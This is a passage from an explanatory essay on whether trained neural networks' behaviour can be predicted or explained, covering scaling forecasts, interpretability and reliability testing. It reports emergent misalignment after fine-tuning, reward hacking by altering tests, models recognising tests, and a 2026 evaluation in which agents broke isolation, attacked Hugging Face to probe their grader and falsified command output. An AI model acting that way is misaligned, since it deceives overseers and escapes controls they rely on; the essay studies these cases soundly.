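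The jump can still matter even when another measure shows smooth improvement. A bank that needs all ten digits of an account number has little use for a model that usually gets nine right. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) asks whether an ability should still count as emergent if it looks sudden on one scale and gradual on another. The gradual scale helps with forecasting only if someone can find it before the jump.

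Some jumps remain on any scale. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes an artificial retrieval task that a transformer can't solve unless it has a minimum number of layers, which depends on the task's difficulty. Anyone who knows that minimum can predict that a network with fewer layers will fail, so a sudden change can be easier to foresee than a gradual one.

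Chance also affects the outcome of training. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) compared small networks that were trained on addition and tested on longer numbers than they had trained on. The networks differed only in their random seed, which sets such things as the starting weights. Their results fell into two clusters, which remained when the researchers replaced the all-or-nothing score with a continuous one. In such a case, a forecaster can at best give the probability that a training run will succeed.

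*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) similarly reports that several continuous measures change abruptly at the same point in training. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo had accepted that some jumps might be real, so these findings limit their argument without refuting it. But these results come from small networks or artificial tasks, and don't show how many of the jumps in large models are real.

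### Forecasting test scores

OpenAI tried to forecast GPT-4's ability to solve the short programming problems in HumanEval, as well as its loss. Using models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing, it forecast the average logarithm of the pass rate, which is how often a model's program for a problem works. OpenAI used the logarithm because it changes more gradually than the pass rate, just as the logarithm of p^10 in the ten-step example, 10 × log p, changes much more gradually than p^10.

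OpenAI's engineers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. OpenAI published the results for one group, where the forecast was very accurate. It reports that the forecasts for the other groups were almost as good, with the main exception of the easiest group, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected. The method works only for problems that even the small models solve occasionally, because a forecaster can't extrapolate from a pass rate of zero.

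The same report describes a trend that reversed. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model has to judge whether a bet was sensible when it was made, even if it turned out badly. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do badly, but it did very well.

A more general approach uses a model's loss, which *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found predicts its performance on other tasks. On some of them, scores started to improve only when the loss fell below a certain value, and according to *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025), this threshold remained even with continuous scoring. Engineers who know the threshold can use a scaling law to estimate how much computing a model will need to reach it. But to find the threshold, they usually need some models that have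 already crossed it.

In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Nicholas Lourie, Michael Hu and Kyunghyun Cho checked how often such forecasts work. They reanalysed published data and found that scores closely followed a simple trend in only 39 per cent of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment, such as using different text to measure the loss, could alter the trend completely. OpenAI's success with HumanEval therefore doesn't show that a typical test score is easy to forecast.

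Scores rise more steadily when many tests are combined, as the research organisation Epoch AI does in its Capabilities Index. On this index, GPT-4 (March 2023) scores 125.8, GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150 and GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) scores 167. In *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, Epoch estimates that the best score has risen by about 15 points a year since April 2024. Extending that trend from GPT-5's score would have given a forecast of about 166 for September 2026.

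But progress before April 2024 had been only about half as fast. Extending the older rate from GPT-4 would have given about 154 for September 2026, far below the actual figure. An index like this is easy to extrapolate while the rate of progress is steady, but we can't predict from the trend line when the rate will next change. Nor can a user infer from a score of 167 whether the model can do a particular job.

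### Training on one task and changing conduct on others

A model's dispositions, such as whether it tends to give harmful advice, are even harder to predict. The best-known example is in *Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper by Jan Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, a finished OpenAI model, by training it a little further on a small set of 6,000 examples. In each example, someone asked for help with a program and received code with a security flaw and no warning about it.

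The researchers then asked the model questions that had nothing to do with programming, such as what it would do if it ruled the world, or what to do when bored. On eight selected questions, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20 per cent of the time, claiming, for example, that AI systems should enslave people. The original model gave no such answers to the same questions.

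Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for insecure code for a security class. That model answered the unrelated questions normally, so the code alone didn't cause the change. The result suggests that fine-tuning taught the first model something about the sort of assistant that gives people flawed code without telling them.

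The team found this result by accident. Before publishing, they showed other researchers a list of possible outcomes, and those researchers judged the real ones highly surprising. "Emergent" here thus means unexpected, and nobody has shown that the behaviour can't be derived. A later version of the work, published in *Nature* in January 2026, reported harmful answers in up to 50 per cent of cases with some models.

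The loss couldn't have revealed the change, because it measured only how well the model predicted the flawed code, and by that measure the fine-tuning succeeded. As with the tails in Lem's story, the change was in something nobody had included in the test.

Once researchers knew about the effect, they could begin to predict its details. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the effect is broad but uneven, so a model may answer one question badly and another normally. They recorded the numbers inside the model as it read each question before fine-tuning, and from these could partly predict how well it would answer that question afterwards. They also varied the training schedule, but didn't find one that clearly reduced the wider harm while teaching the narrow task equally well.

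### Averages and particular behaviours

Simon and colleagues compare the study of quantities such as a network's loss and sharpness to physics, the study of its internal mechanisms to biology, and the study of its capabilities, personality and goals to psychology. The best forecasts so far have come from the physics. A network's loss is an average over an enormous number of tokens, so the network's peculiarities largely cancel out, and small networks show the same trend as large ones. Ashby's astrophysicists could ignore the path of each star for a similar reason.

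A network's answer to a single question is harder to predict than its average performance, and scores on particular tests fall in between. Some of these scores become predictable once researchers find a measure that changes gradually in small models. The cyberneticians' doubts about prediction therefore hold up better for a trained network's particular behaviours than for its average performance. Even for those behaviours, the evidence is that people usually lack a shortcut for predicting them, and no one has proved that none exists. Within about a year, emergent misalignment went from a surprise to something researchers could partly forecast, but only after a team had trained a model, asked it unrelated questions and noticed that the answers were strange.

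## Can the workings of a trained network be recovered afterwards?

The neuroanatomist Valentino Braitenberg thought people were poor at working out a mechanism from its behaviour. His 1984 book *Vehicles* describes imaginary robots with hardly any parts. One has a light sensor and a motor on each side, and each sensor speeds up the motor on the opposite side. If a lamp is on the left, the left sensor receives more light, so the right motor runs faster and the robot turns towards the lamp and charges at it. If each sensor drives the motor on its own side, the robot turns away instead. Someone who saw only the movements might call the first robot aggressive and the second timid.

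Braitenberg summed this up as the "law of uphill analysis and downhill invention". *Braitenberg Vehicles* explains that guessing a structure from its behaviour is much harder than creating a structure that produces the behaviour. Robohub's *Simple robots, complex behaviors* (2015) quotes Braitenberg's related remark that people who analyse a mechanism tend to overestimate its complexity.

An analyst can inspect every part of a trained network, but no designer can explain what a part is for. Interpretability researchers try to explain a network's behaviour from its internal workings, often by looking for circuits, small parts of the network that carry out identifiable steps. Plausible explanations of this kind are easy to make up, so a good one should also predict what the network will do on new inputs, or after someone changes something inside it.

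### Brain research on a microprocessor

Complete access to a machine does not guarantee an explanation of how it works. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied standard methods from brain research to the MOS 6502, the processor in the Apple I. Engineers understand this chip at every level, so Jonas and Kording could compare their findings with the right answer. Another team had photographed the chip through a microscope and worked out how its 3,510 transistors were connected. A simulation based on this map was accurate enough to run the video games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

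Jonas and Kording disabled one transistor at a time, much as neurologists learn from injuries to the brain. Disabling any of 1,565 transistors made no difference, and disabling any of 1,560 others stopped all three games from starting. The remaining 385 mattered for only some of the games. A transistor that mattered only for Donkey Kong was part of something like an adder, which that game happened to need, so calling it a Donkey Kong transistor would be misleading. Jonas and Kording did not expect the results to carry over to other games, so the experiment fails the test of new inputs.

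Some transistors switched on at rates that closely followed the brightness of the pixel most recently drawn on the screen, although the five examples examined had no direct role in setting it. A statistical method for tracing influence between regions of the chip correctly found that the registers, which hold numbers in use, affect the accumulator, which collects results. It missed the accumulator's influence on the registers when the chip ran the game Pitfall. Another method reduced the activity of all the transistors to six patterns, a few of which matched the processor's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory. Knowing about these signals does little to explain how the processor computes.

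An engineering student learns that the processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, sends numbers to the circuit that adds or subtracts them, and stores the result. This account ignores most details of the transistors, yet it predicts what the processor will do with a program nobody has run. So a short description existed, but the methods did not find it. The games may have made the task harder, since each one uses many parts of the chip at once. Jonas and Kording thought disabling transistors would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

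### A network that adds on a dial

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues studied a single operation and produced one of the most complete explanations of a trained network so far. They trained small transformers to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of 55 + 71, where the answer is 13 because the ordinary sum is 126. A twelve-hour clock works the same way, since five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock.

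Their main network had one layer with 512 units, and roughly 227,000 weights in all. It received each number as an arbitrary symbol, with nothing to indicate that 55 comes after 54. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible sums, and it learned to answer nearly all the others correctly.

The network first turns each number into a rotation, which we can picture as a pointer moving around a dial with 113 equally spaced marks. The number a becomes the angle wa, where w = 2πk/113 and k is the whole number of marks the pointer moves for each unit of a. The network represents this angle by its cosine and sine, which give the position of the pointer's tip.

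It then combines the two rotations, using identities familiar from school trigonometry:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)

A full turn brings the dial back to where it started, so the network gets the remainder without dividing. If k is 1, the numbers 55 and 71 together turn the dial 126 marks, which leaves it at mark 13.

Finally, the network gives every possible answer c a score based on

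cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc).

This equals 1 if c is the right answer and is smaller otherwise, so the network picks the answer with the highest score.

With a single dial, some wrong answers would score almost as high as the right one. If k is 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 puts the dial 14 × 8 = 112 marks from the right position. That is one mark short of a full turn, so the wrong answer scores 0.998, compared with 1 for the right answer. The network avoids this problem by adding up the scores of five dials, with k equal to 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the answer that is wrong by 8 scores about 1.4.

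Nanda and colleagues had good evidence that the network works this way. The weights that turn its units' activity into scores consist almost entirely of ten patterns, a cosine and a sine for each dial. Of the 512 units, 433 respond mainly to a single dial.

Interventions gave stronger support. Removing any one of the five dials from the scores made the network considerably worse, while removing everything except the dials cut its loss by 70 per cent. Deleting the ten patterns from the activity of the units raised the loss to 5.27, which is worse than the 4.73 the network would get by giving all 113 answers the same probability.

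The explanation can also replace the network's output. A sum of five cosines, each multiplied by a fitted coefficient, accounts for 95 per cent of the variation in the network's scores. This formula has a lower loss than the network on addition problems outside the training set, so most of the variation it leaves out is probably noise.

### Two ways of using a circle

The network soon memorised its training examples and answered all of them correctly, but it did badly on other sums. After about 10,000 passes through the examples, its accuracy on new sums rose abruptly to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking".

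Once Nanda and colleagues knew about the five dials, they could measure how well the network would have done at earlier stages of training using only those. The dials had begun to form after about 1,400 passes, long before the jump. Training also included weight decay, which steadily pushes weights towards smaller values. This favoured the dials, which need smaller weights than a memorised table, and the jump came as the network lost its memorised answers. As with Thompson's evolved chip, the history of the search helped to explain the result. But the researchers had to understand the finished network first, and they could not have predicted when the jump would happen.

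According to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Vikrant Varma and colleagues later came closer to a forecast by describing grokking as a competition between a circuit that memorises and a circuit that generalises. Memorising takes larger weights as the number of examples grows, while a general method needs weights of about the same size for any number. With few enough examples, the network should therefore memorise. They predicted that a network which had learned the general method would lose it if training continued on a much smaller set, and that some networks would learn the general method only partly. Experiments confirmed both predictions.

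Other networks trained on the same task may work differently. *Clustering and Alignment* (2024) describes a finding by Zhong and colleagues that transformers learn one of two algorithms, called Clock and Pizza. Clock combines rotations in the way just described. Pizza also places the numbers on a circle, but then takes the point halfway between them. The line from the centre through this midpoint lies halfway between the two angles, which is enough to work out their sum. If the two numbers lie almost opposite each other, the midpoint is too close to the centre to give a clear direction, so the network has to rely on its other dials.

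Two networks can therefore give the same answers for different reasons, so an explanation of one may not fit the other. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that a single algorithm, described abstractly enough, covers such cases. This may help with modular addition, but most of what a language model does doesn't involve moving around a circle. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), which looks for shared algorithms in a wider family of operations, points out that this use of sines and cosines is specific to modular addition.

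### Following one answer through a language model

Most units in the modular-addition network serve a single dial, but a unit in a language model often responds to several things that seem unrelated, possibly because the model represents more concepts than it has units. In *Circuit Tracing*, researchers at Anthropic dealt with this by training a second model to imitate parts of the first. The second model's units, called features, are rarely active and often correspond to something a person can name, such as Texas or words that rhyme with "it".

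In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller commercial models, using a replacement model with 30 million features. For a given prompt, they drew a graph of how the features influence one another and lead to the model's answer. They then removed the less important connections and grouped features with similar meanings.

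When asked to complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, Claude answered "Austin". It might have memorised this from similar sentences or worked out the state first. The graph suggested that it did some of both. Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, and these combined with features for a capital city to produce "Austin". A shortcut also led to "Austin" without going through Texas.

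The researchers tested this in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features became weaker and Claude named the capitals of other states. They then replaced the Texas features with California features from a similar prompt about Oakland, and Claude answered "Sacramento". If the shortcut were the whole explanation, this swap shouldn't have produced California's capital.

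Lindsey and colleagues also examined how Claude adds 36 and 59. One set of features estimates the rough total, while another computes that numbers ending in 6 and 9 add up to a number ending in 5. Together these give 95. But when asked how it got the answer, Claude described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and then adding the tens. Claude had learned to add and to explain addition from different aspects of its training, so its explanation is not a reliable guide to its mechanism.

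The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in some surprising places, including a list of references where Claude had to predict the year in which volume 36 of the journal *Polymer* appeared. The journal was founded in 1960, so the answer is 1959 + 36, or 1995. When the researchers replaced the feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the predicted year changed to 1998. An explanation found in a simple sum had correctly predicted the effect of an intervention on a very different text.

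Such explanations don't always predict so well. When Claude writes a rhyming couplet, features for a word that could end the second line sometimes become active before it starts that line. Researchers inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at this point in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended the line with the corresponding word in 70 per cent of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined.

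Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from these successes, and even there they think they found only a small fraction of the mechanisms. *Circuit Tracing* reports that the best replacement model had the same most likely next token as the original on only half of the prompts. To make up the difference, the researchers add an error term for each prompt, which they can't interpret. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much it uses each earlier word, so the graphs don't explain those patterns. In a prompt that asked for the opposite of "small", one crucial step depended on an attention pattern, and the graph missed it.

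### Networks trained to be readable

Researchers at OpenAI tried changing the network instead of the tools for studying it. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. A zero weight means no connection, so each unit receives signals from only a few others, and a person can follow those signals.

The researchers gave these sparse models and ordinary ones a set of simple tasks, then removed as much of each model as they could while it still did the task. The circuits that remained were about 16 times smaller in the sparse models than in ordinary models with a similar overall loss. Each circuit could do its task alone. It was also necessary, because the model did badly when the researchers removed only the circuit.

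*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends this to single weights. Weights that are zero need no explanation, and the paper reports that people can explain a substantial fraction of the rest, far more than in an ordinary model.

Sparse models take much more computing to train and run than ordinary models of the same ability, partly because today's chips are designed for full tables of numbers, so no company would currently build its main product this way. The OpenAI researchers therefore also trained sparse models alongside an existing ordinary model, with "bridges" that translate the internal signals of one model into those of the other. A signal can pass through some layers of each model and still lead to good predictions. This could let researchers study an ordinary model through a readable sparse partner, provided the two work in the same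 way.

Processor designers also restrict themselves to machines that people can describe briefly, but they decide what each module will do. The builders of a sparse model decide only that there will be few connections, and then have to find out what those connections do.

### Words a model is ready to use

A more recent method looks for concepts that a model could put into words, whether or not it does. Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic presented it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They borrowed the idea of a workspace from a theory of consciousness. People can describe and reason about only a small part of what goes on in their brains. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) gives the example of breathing and posture, which the brain controls without our noticing. Gurnee and colleagues argue that language models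 have a similar division.

The Jacobian lens, named after the mathematical term for a table of slopes, measures how a model's internal activity affects its later output, averaged over many contexts, as MindBlog's *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains. Suppose increasing some internal number by one raises the later score of the word "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, an average effect of 2. When the internal number is high, the lens will therefore suggest that the model is ready to say "spider", even if the word never appears in its answer.

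Gurnee and colleagues present evidence that a model can report the concepts the lens finds and that it uses them as intermediate steps in silent reasoning. The unspoken "Texas" in the question about Dallas would be one such step. But the lens averages over many texts, so it predicts the typical effect of a small change, which may differ from the effect in a particular text. The lens is also designed to find things a model can put into words, and Claude's mistaken account of how it added 36 and 59 suggests that a model may be unable to put important parts of a calculation into words.

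The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache commented on the work in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* (2026). They had discussed it several times with Jack Lindsey, one of the researchers, and Anthropic's team revised the paper partly in response to their questions. Their scrutiny was useful, but it was not an independent replication. Hugging Face's *J-Space* reproduces a small example on a model that anyone can download. It concludes that the findings do not show whether Claude has subjective experiences.

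### How hard is it to find a circuit?

Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, studied how much computing it takes to find circuits. They call a set of units a sufficient circuit if it gives the same output as the whole network when all the other units are switched off. The whole network always meets this definition, so a researcher wants a much smaller set. A network with 512 units has about 10^154 possible sets.

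It is easy to check whether a candidate circuit gives the right output for one input. But Adolfi and colleagues proved that deciding whether a circuit below a given size exists is NP-complete, so every known method can take exponentially long in the worst case. Finding a circuit that works for every input is harder still, because even checking a candidate can then take exponentially long. The difficulty remains even if the network is shallow or if we accept a circuit that is only close to the smallest possible size.

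Unlike Rice's theorem, these results leave the question answerable in principle. A researcher could try every set of units, but that would take too much computation.

A sufficient circuit is easy to find if it may include unnecessary units. A researcher can switch off units one at a time until the behaviour breaks, which must happen at some point because the complete network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't. The units that were on just before the break form a sufficient circuit, and the last unit switched off is one that the circuit needs. This takes at most one test per unit, but the circuit may contain hundreds of units that contribute nothing. Adolfi and colleagues think that existing automated tools often solve this easier problem, which would explain why the circuits these tools find can be larger than necessary or fail on other inputs.

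The proofs concern the worst case, so they don't show that circuits in ordinary trained networks are this hard to find. Adolfi and colleagues accept that real networks might have structure that makes the search easier, but they think the evidence so far is against it. The modular-addition network is at least one exception. Nanda and colleagues noticed that its units responded in regular waves, guessed what kind of mathematics would produce this and tested the guess. They found the algorithm this way rather than by trying sets of units.

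Jonas and Kording also thought that a good hypothesis about a brain or a processor would be fairly easy to test but hard to think of. Adolfi and van Rooij (2023) found that looking for circuits in a network remains hard even with a complete map of it and full access to its activity.

### When an explanation passes the wrong test

An explanation is faithful if it describes how the network actually reaches its output. Researchers can easily mistake an unfaithful explanation for a faithful one. Suppose they test a proposed circuit by asking for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, Houston or El Paso. A circuit that always answers "Austin" would pass every test, but it would fail if asked about Oakland. Adolfi and colleagues similarly distinguish a circuit that matches the network on known inputs from one that matches it on all inputs.

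Testing a replacement model only on new inputs isn't always enough, because it can reach the right answers through different steps from the original model. Lindsey and colleagues use the term "mechanistic unfaithfulness" for steps in their graphs that don't exist in the original model. Interventions inside the original model can reveal such steps, but some of theirs could not have. Their method holds activity in the earlier layers at chosen values, which guarantees that some of the predicted effects will appear. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's answer, such as the change from "Austin" to "Sacramento".

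Even a change in the answer can mislead if the intervention is too unnatural. To make Claude give a synonym instead of an opposite, the researchers had to insert the features for synonyms at six times their normal strength. Such a strong signal might affect the answer through connections that matter little in ordinary use. Switching units off raises a similar problem. If a unit's output is always close to 5, setting it to zero gives later units an input they never normally receive, and any damage may come from that. Some researchers instead set the unit to its average output, which is closer to normal conditions.

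### More modest aims

Neel Nanda, who led the work on modular addition, now runs the interpretability team at Google DeepMind. In late 2025 the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. It would choose problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and judge its methods by whether they help with measurable versions of them. Nanda (2025) noted in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that simple ways of changing a model's internal activity had sometimes worked better than complex ones.

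Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, describes a similar change in his hopes. Researchers can't know everything that happens inside a model, but identifying 90 per cent of the concepts it uses, 90 per cent of the time, may be enough if they also have other safeguards. That would be a big improvement on getting satisfying insight into a quarter of prompts.

In the discussion of *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one commenter objected to choosing research by its expected usefulness, arguing that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted what their theories would change before developing them. This is a reasonable argument for letting some people continue the more ambitious work, and the DeepMind team asked only that more researchers take the practical approach. The team's decision reflects a judgement about where effort will produce results soonest, and is not evidence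 that a full explanation is impossible.

### How short can the description be?

Von Neumann suspected that the simplest description of what a visual brain does might be the brain's own wiring. The equivalent claim is false for the modular-addition network, because a few lines of trigonometry, five values of k and five coefficients can replace its weights, which number about 227,000. But the network's task, adding two numbers and taking a remainder, could already be defined in one sentence, and nobody has managed to define visual analogy that simply.

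The best description of Claude 3.5 Haiku is still very long. It has 30 million features, most without a carefully checked label, and each prompt needs its own graph. Some parts recur in different contexts, such as the feature for "6 plus 9", which appeared both in sums and in a list of references. The more often this happens, the shorter a full description could be, because it would not have to explain each case separately. But nobody knows how much shorter it would get.

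In another sense, trained networks often do have a short description. Anyone with the training program, the examples and the random starting weights can produce the same network again. For modular addition, this takes a small program and about 3,800 sums. A language model needs an enormous amount of text, but its training program is still short compared with its weights. However, dials appear nowhere in this recipe, and Nanda and colleagues had to do a lot of manual work to discover them.

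So far, large language models fit Trautteur's version of the conjecture, because how they are made is simpler to describe than what they do. That may change, since the methods Jonas and Kording tried also failed to find a short account of the microprocessor, even though engineers already had one.

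## How can a machine be trusted when its behaviour cannot be deduced?

Many people already rely on large language models, though nobody has a short account of what one will do. Most of their evidence about a model's reliability comes from trials in which someone ran it on many inputs and counted the failures.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose a machine completes 10,000 independent trials without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which is about 5 per cent when p is 3 in 10,000 and smaller when p is higher. A statistician can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is at most about 3 in 10,000. In general, n trials without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n at the same confidence level.

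A failure rate of 3 in 10,000 still means 300,000 failures in a billion uses. The machine may be much more reliable than that, but the trials don't show it. To lower the bound to one failure in a billion, a tester needs three billion clean trials. Aviation regulators ask for roughly this standard, per hour of flight, for faults that could destroy an airliner. Three billion hours is about 340,000 years, or 340 years with a thousand copies running at once. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued in 1993 that nobody can establish this standard for software by testing.

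The calculation also assumes that the trials resemble actual use. If one use in a thousand is of a kind the testers never thought of, and the machine always fails on it, there will be a million failures in a billion uses, however many tests the machine has passed. Thompson's evolved circuit passed its tests on one patch of silicon and did worse on another. Attackers increase the risk because they look for inputs that make the machine fail. Random testing would almost certainly miss a fault that affects one input in 10^20, but someone who knows that input can trigger the fault at will.

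The 64-digit adder needed only eight checks because algebra extended their results to every other input. A tester who can't use a machine's structure can't extend results this way, and can only count how many tests the machine passes.

### When the test does the selecting

A clean record is weaker evidence when the same test also helped to choose the machine. If an engineer gives 100 trials each to 1,000 candidates that all fail 5 per cent of the time, each has a 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, chance of a clean record, so about six will pass by luck. The 3/n rule would put their failure rate at no more than 3 per cent, when it is actually 5 per cent. The engineer can correct this by testing them on new trials, where each will fail about five times in a hundred.

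New trials don't help if the test rewards the wrong thing. The evolved sorting program that returned an empty list would have passed the same test on any list. In AI training, the equivalent problem is called reward hacking. In reinforcement learning, a program called a grader scores a model's attempts at a task, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. A model trained to make a faulty program pass its tests may therefore learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program.

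In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents routinely took deceptive or overreaching actions on hard tasks, either to finish the work or to appear to finish it. Agents are models that can act by running commands or using other tools. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power. The evidence therefore supports worries about agents cheating much more strongly than worries about agents seeking power.

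Tests can also mislead if a machine detects them and behaves differently, which it can do without awareness. Volkswagen sold diesel cars whose software recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned up the pollution controls until the test ended. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that rule deliberately, but training can produce similar behaviour in a neural network if test questions look different from real ones. Ofria's self-copying programs passed his test in a similar way.

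A model that recognises tests could pass every one and still fail regularly in use. OpenAI now advises developers to track whether their models recognise tests and to decide what level of recognition would block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

Norbert Wiener worried about the speed of machines and the goals people give them. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he rejected the popular belief that a machine can produce only what people put into it. He pointed to Arthur Samuel's checkers program, which could learn to beat Samuel after 10 to 20 hours of play.

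Wiener allowed that people might eventually understand everything a machine does, but they might need at least as long as the machine takes to do it, or even generations. This is the lack of a shortcut that matters to an operator, because even a driver who understands the car well will hit the wall if they react too slowly.

An off switch is not enough, because the operator has to know when to use it. Wiener compared an operator without this knowledge to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who can't stand because the brain gets no signals about the position of the limbs. He imagined a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity. Its owner could go bankrupt with a warehouse full of unsold bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

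Wiener concluded that if people can't intervene in time, they had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire". His most serious example was a machine that learns to fight a nuclear war by practising on a war game, since it can't learn from real wars. If the game's rules for victory differ from what the country wants, the machine may sacrifice the country to win by those rules.

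Samuel replied in the same journal four months later. "A machine is not a genie, it does not work by magic," he wrote, in a passage reproduced in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*. He argued that a machine has no will, and that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's or follow from them by rules the programmer supplied.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, he called the subject "neither a myth nor a threat to man" (Samuel, 1962). In comments on one of Wiener's earlier papers, he described Wiener's later concern about automation as almost paranoid and objected to blaming the computer for people's failings (Samuel, 1981).

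Samuel's argument works against anyone who thinks a machine must develop a will of its own to be dangerous, but it doesn't answer Wiener's example of the bottle factory, which has no will and does exactly what its owner asked. The danger comes from the consequences of the instructions, and Turing had already explained why people don't see all of them. Samuel's reply also fits trained networks less well than the programs he knew, because developers choose how a network is scored but don't write the rules it follows to score well.

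### An evaluation that went wrong

In July 2026, OpenAI ran a large test of its agents' hacking skills. Each agent had to break into a program through a specified weakness and retrieve a piece of data as proof. Some tasks were accidentally impossible. OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them had communicated through a shared store of software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

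Within hours, the agents worked out how to generate the flags without breaking into anything. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scoring program to check their method as well, so they spent days looking for ways to fool it. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so the original cheat would have passed.

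The package store linked agents that were supposed to be separate, much as the mirror linked the lamp and sensor of Walter's tortoise. The store also undermined the statistics, because a thousand agents that share answers don't provide a thousand independent trials.

In a summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) reports that agents falsified command output in more than 7 per cent of the transcripts examined. These were small, easily noticed experiments, and the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people. The investigators had about 1,300 very long transcripts and six days on site, so they relied heavily on AI agents for the analysis. METR calls the agents used for this analysis "often-unreliable". OpenAI set the investigation's scope, which did not cover how well its safeguards worked.

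### How many responses does a controller need?

Ashby's law of requisite variety limits what any controller can do. Suppose disturbances push a needle 0, 1, 2 or 3 notches to the right, and a controller tries to keep it at zero by turning it back. The table shows where the needle ends up.

| Push | Do nothing | Turn back 1 | Turn back 2 | Turn back 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
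| 1 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

A controller with all four responses can always bring the needle back to 0. One that can only do nothing or turn the needle back one notch can at best limit it to two positions, for example by leaving it at 0 after a push of 0 or 1 and at 2 after a push of 2 or 3.

No number appears twice in a column, so each response can bring only one disturbance to any given position. In general, a controller with R responses can therefore bring at most R disturbances to the same position, so D disturbances will end in at least D/R different positions.

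The law takes this form only if different disturbances lead to different outcomes under the same response, so it does not necessarily rule out human control of complex machines. A supervisor who can only let a machine run or switch it off has two responses, while the machine may have an astronomical number of states. But switching it off gives the same outcome whatever the machine was about to do. A sandbox, a closed environment in which an agent runs, works similarly if it has no internet connection, because it blocks unforeseen messages as well as foreseen ones.

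The supervisor therefore doesn't have to match the machine state for state, but must recognise in time that something is wrong and have a switch that works. The law doesn't cover how to ensure either.

### Does a good regulator contain a model?

In 1970 Roger Conant and Ashby published a theorem under the title "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". Taken at face value, the title means that people can't control a machine without a model of it, which would be a problem for anyone hoping to manage a black box.

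The regulator in the theorem chooses a response r for each state s of the system, and the aim is to make the outcome vary as little as possible. A regulator might give different responses to the same state at different times. If two such responses lead to different outcomes, the regulator can reduce the variation by always using one of them. If they lead to the same outcome, having two is an unnecessary complication. The simplest of the best regulators therefore always gives the same response to the same state, so r = h(s) for some function h.

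Conant and Ashby called this function a model. For the needle, h is the rule "turn back as many notches as the push", which matches the disturbances one for one. But "always switch the machine off" is also a function of the machine's state, and it contains no information about the machine. John Wentworth made this criticism in *Fixing the Good Regulator Theorem* (2021), where he argued that the theorem proves much less than its title claims.

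Wentworth also proved a stronger result for a regulator that must summarise its observations before it is given one of many possible goals. Such a regulator must keep enough information to work out how likely each state of the system is, which is much closer to what people usually mean by a model. A regulator with a single fixed goal, such as preventing one kind of accident, may need very little information about the system.

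### Closed boxes and readable programs

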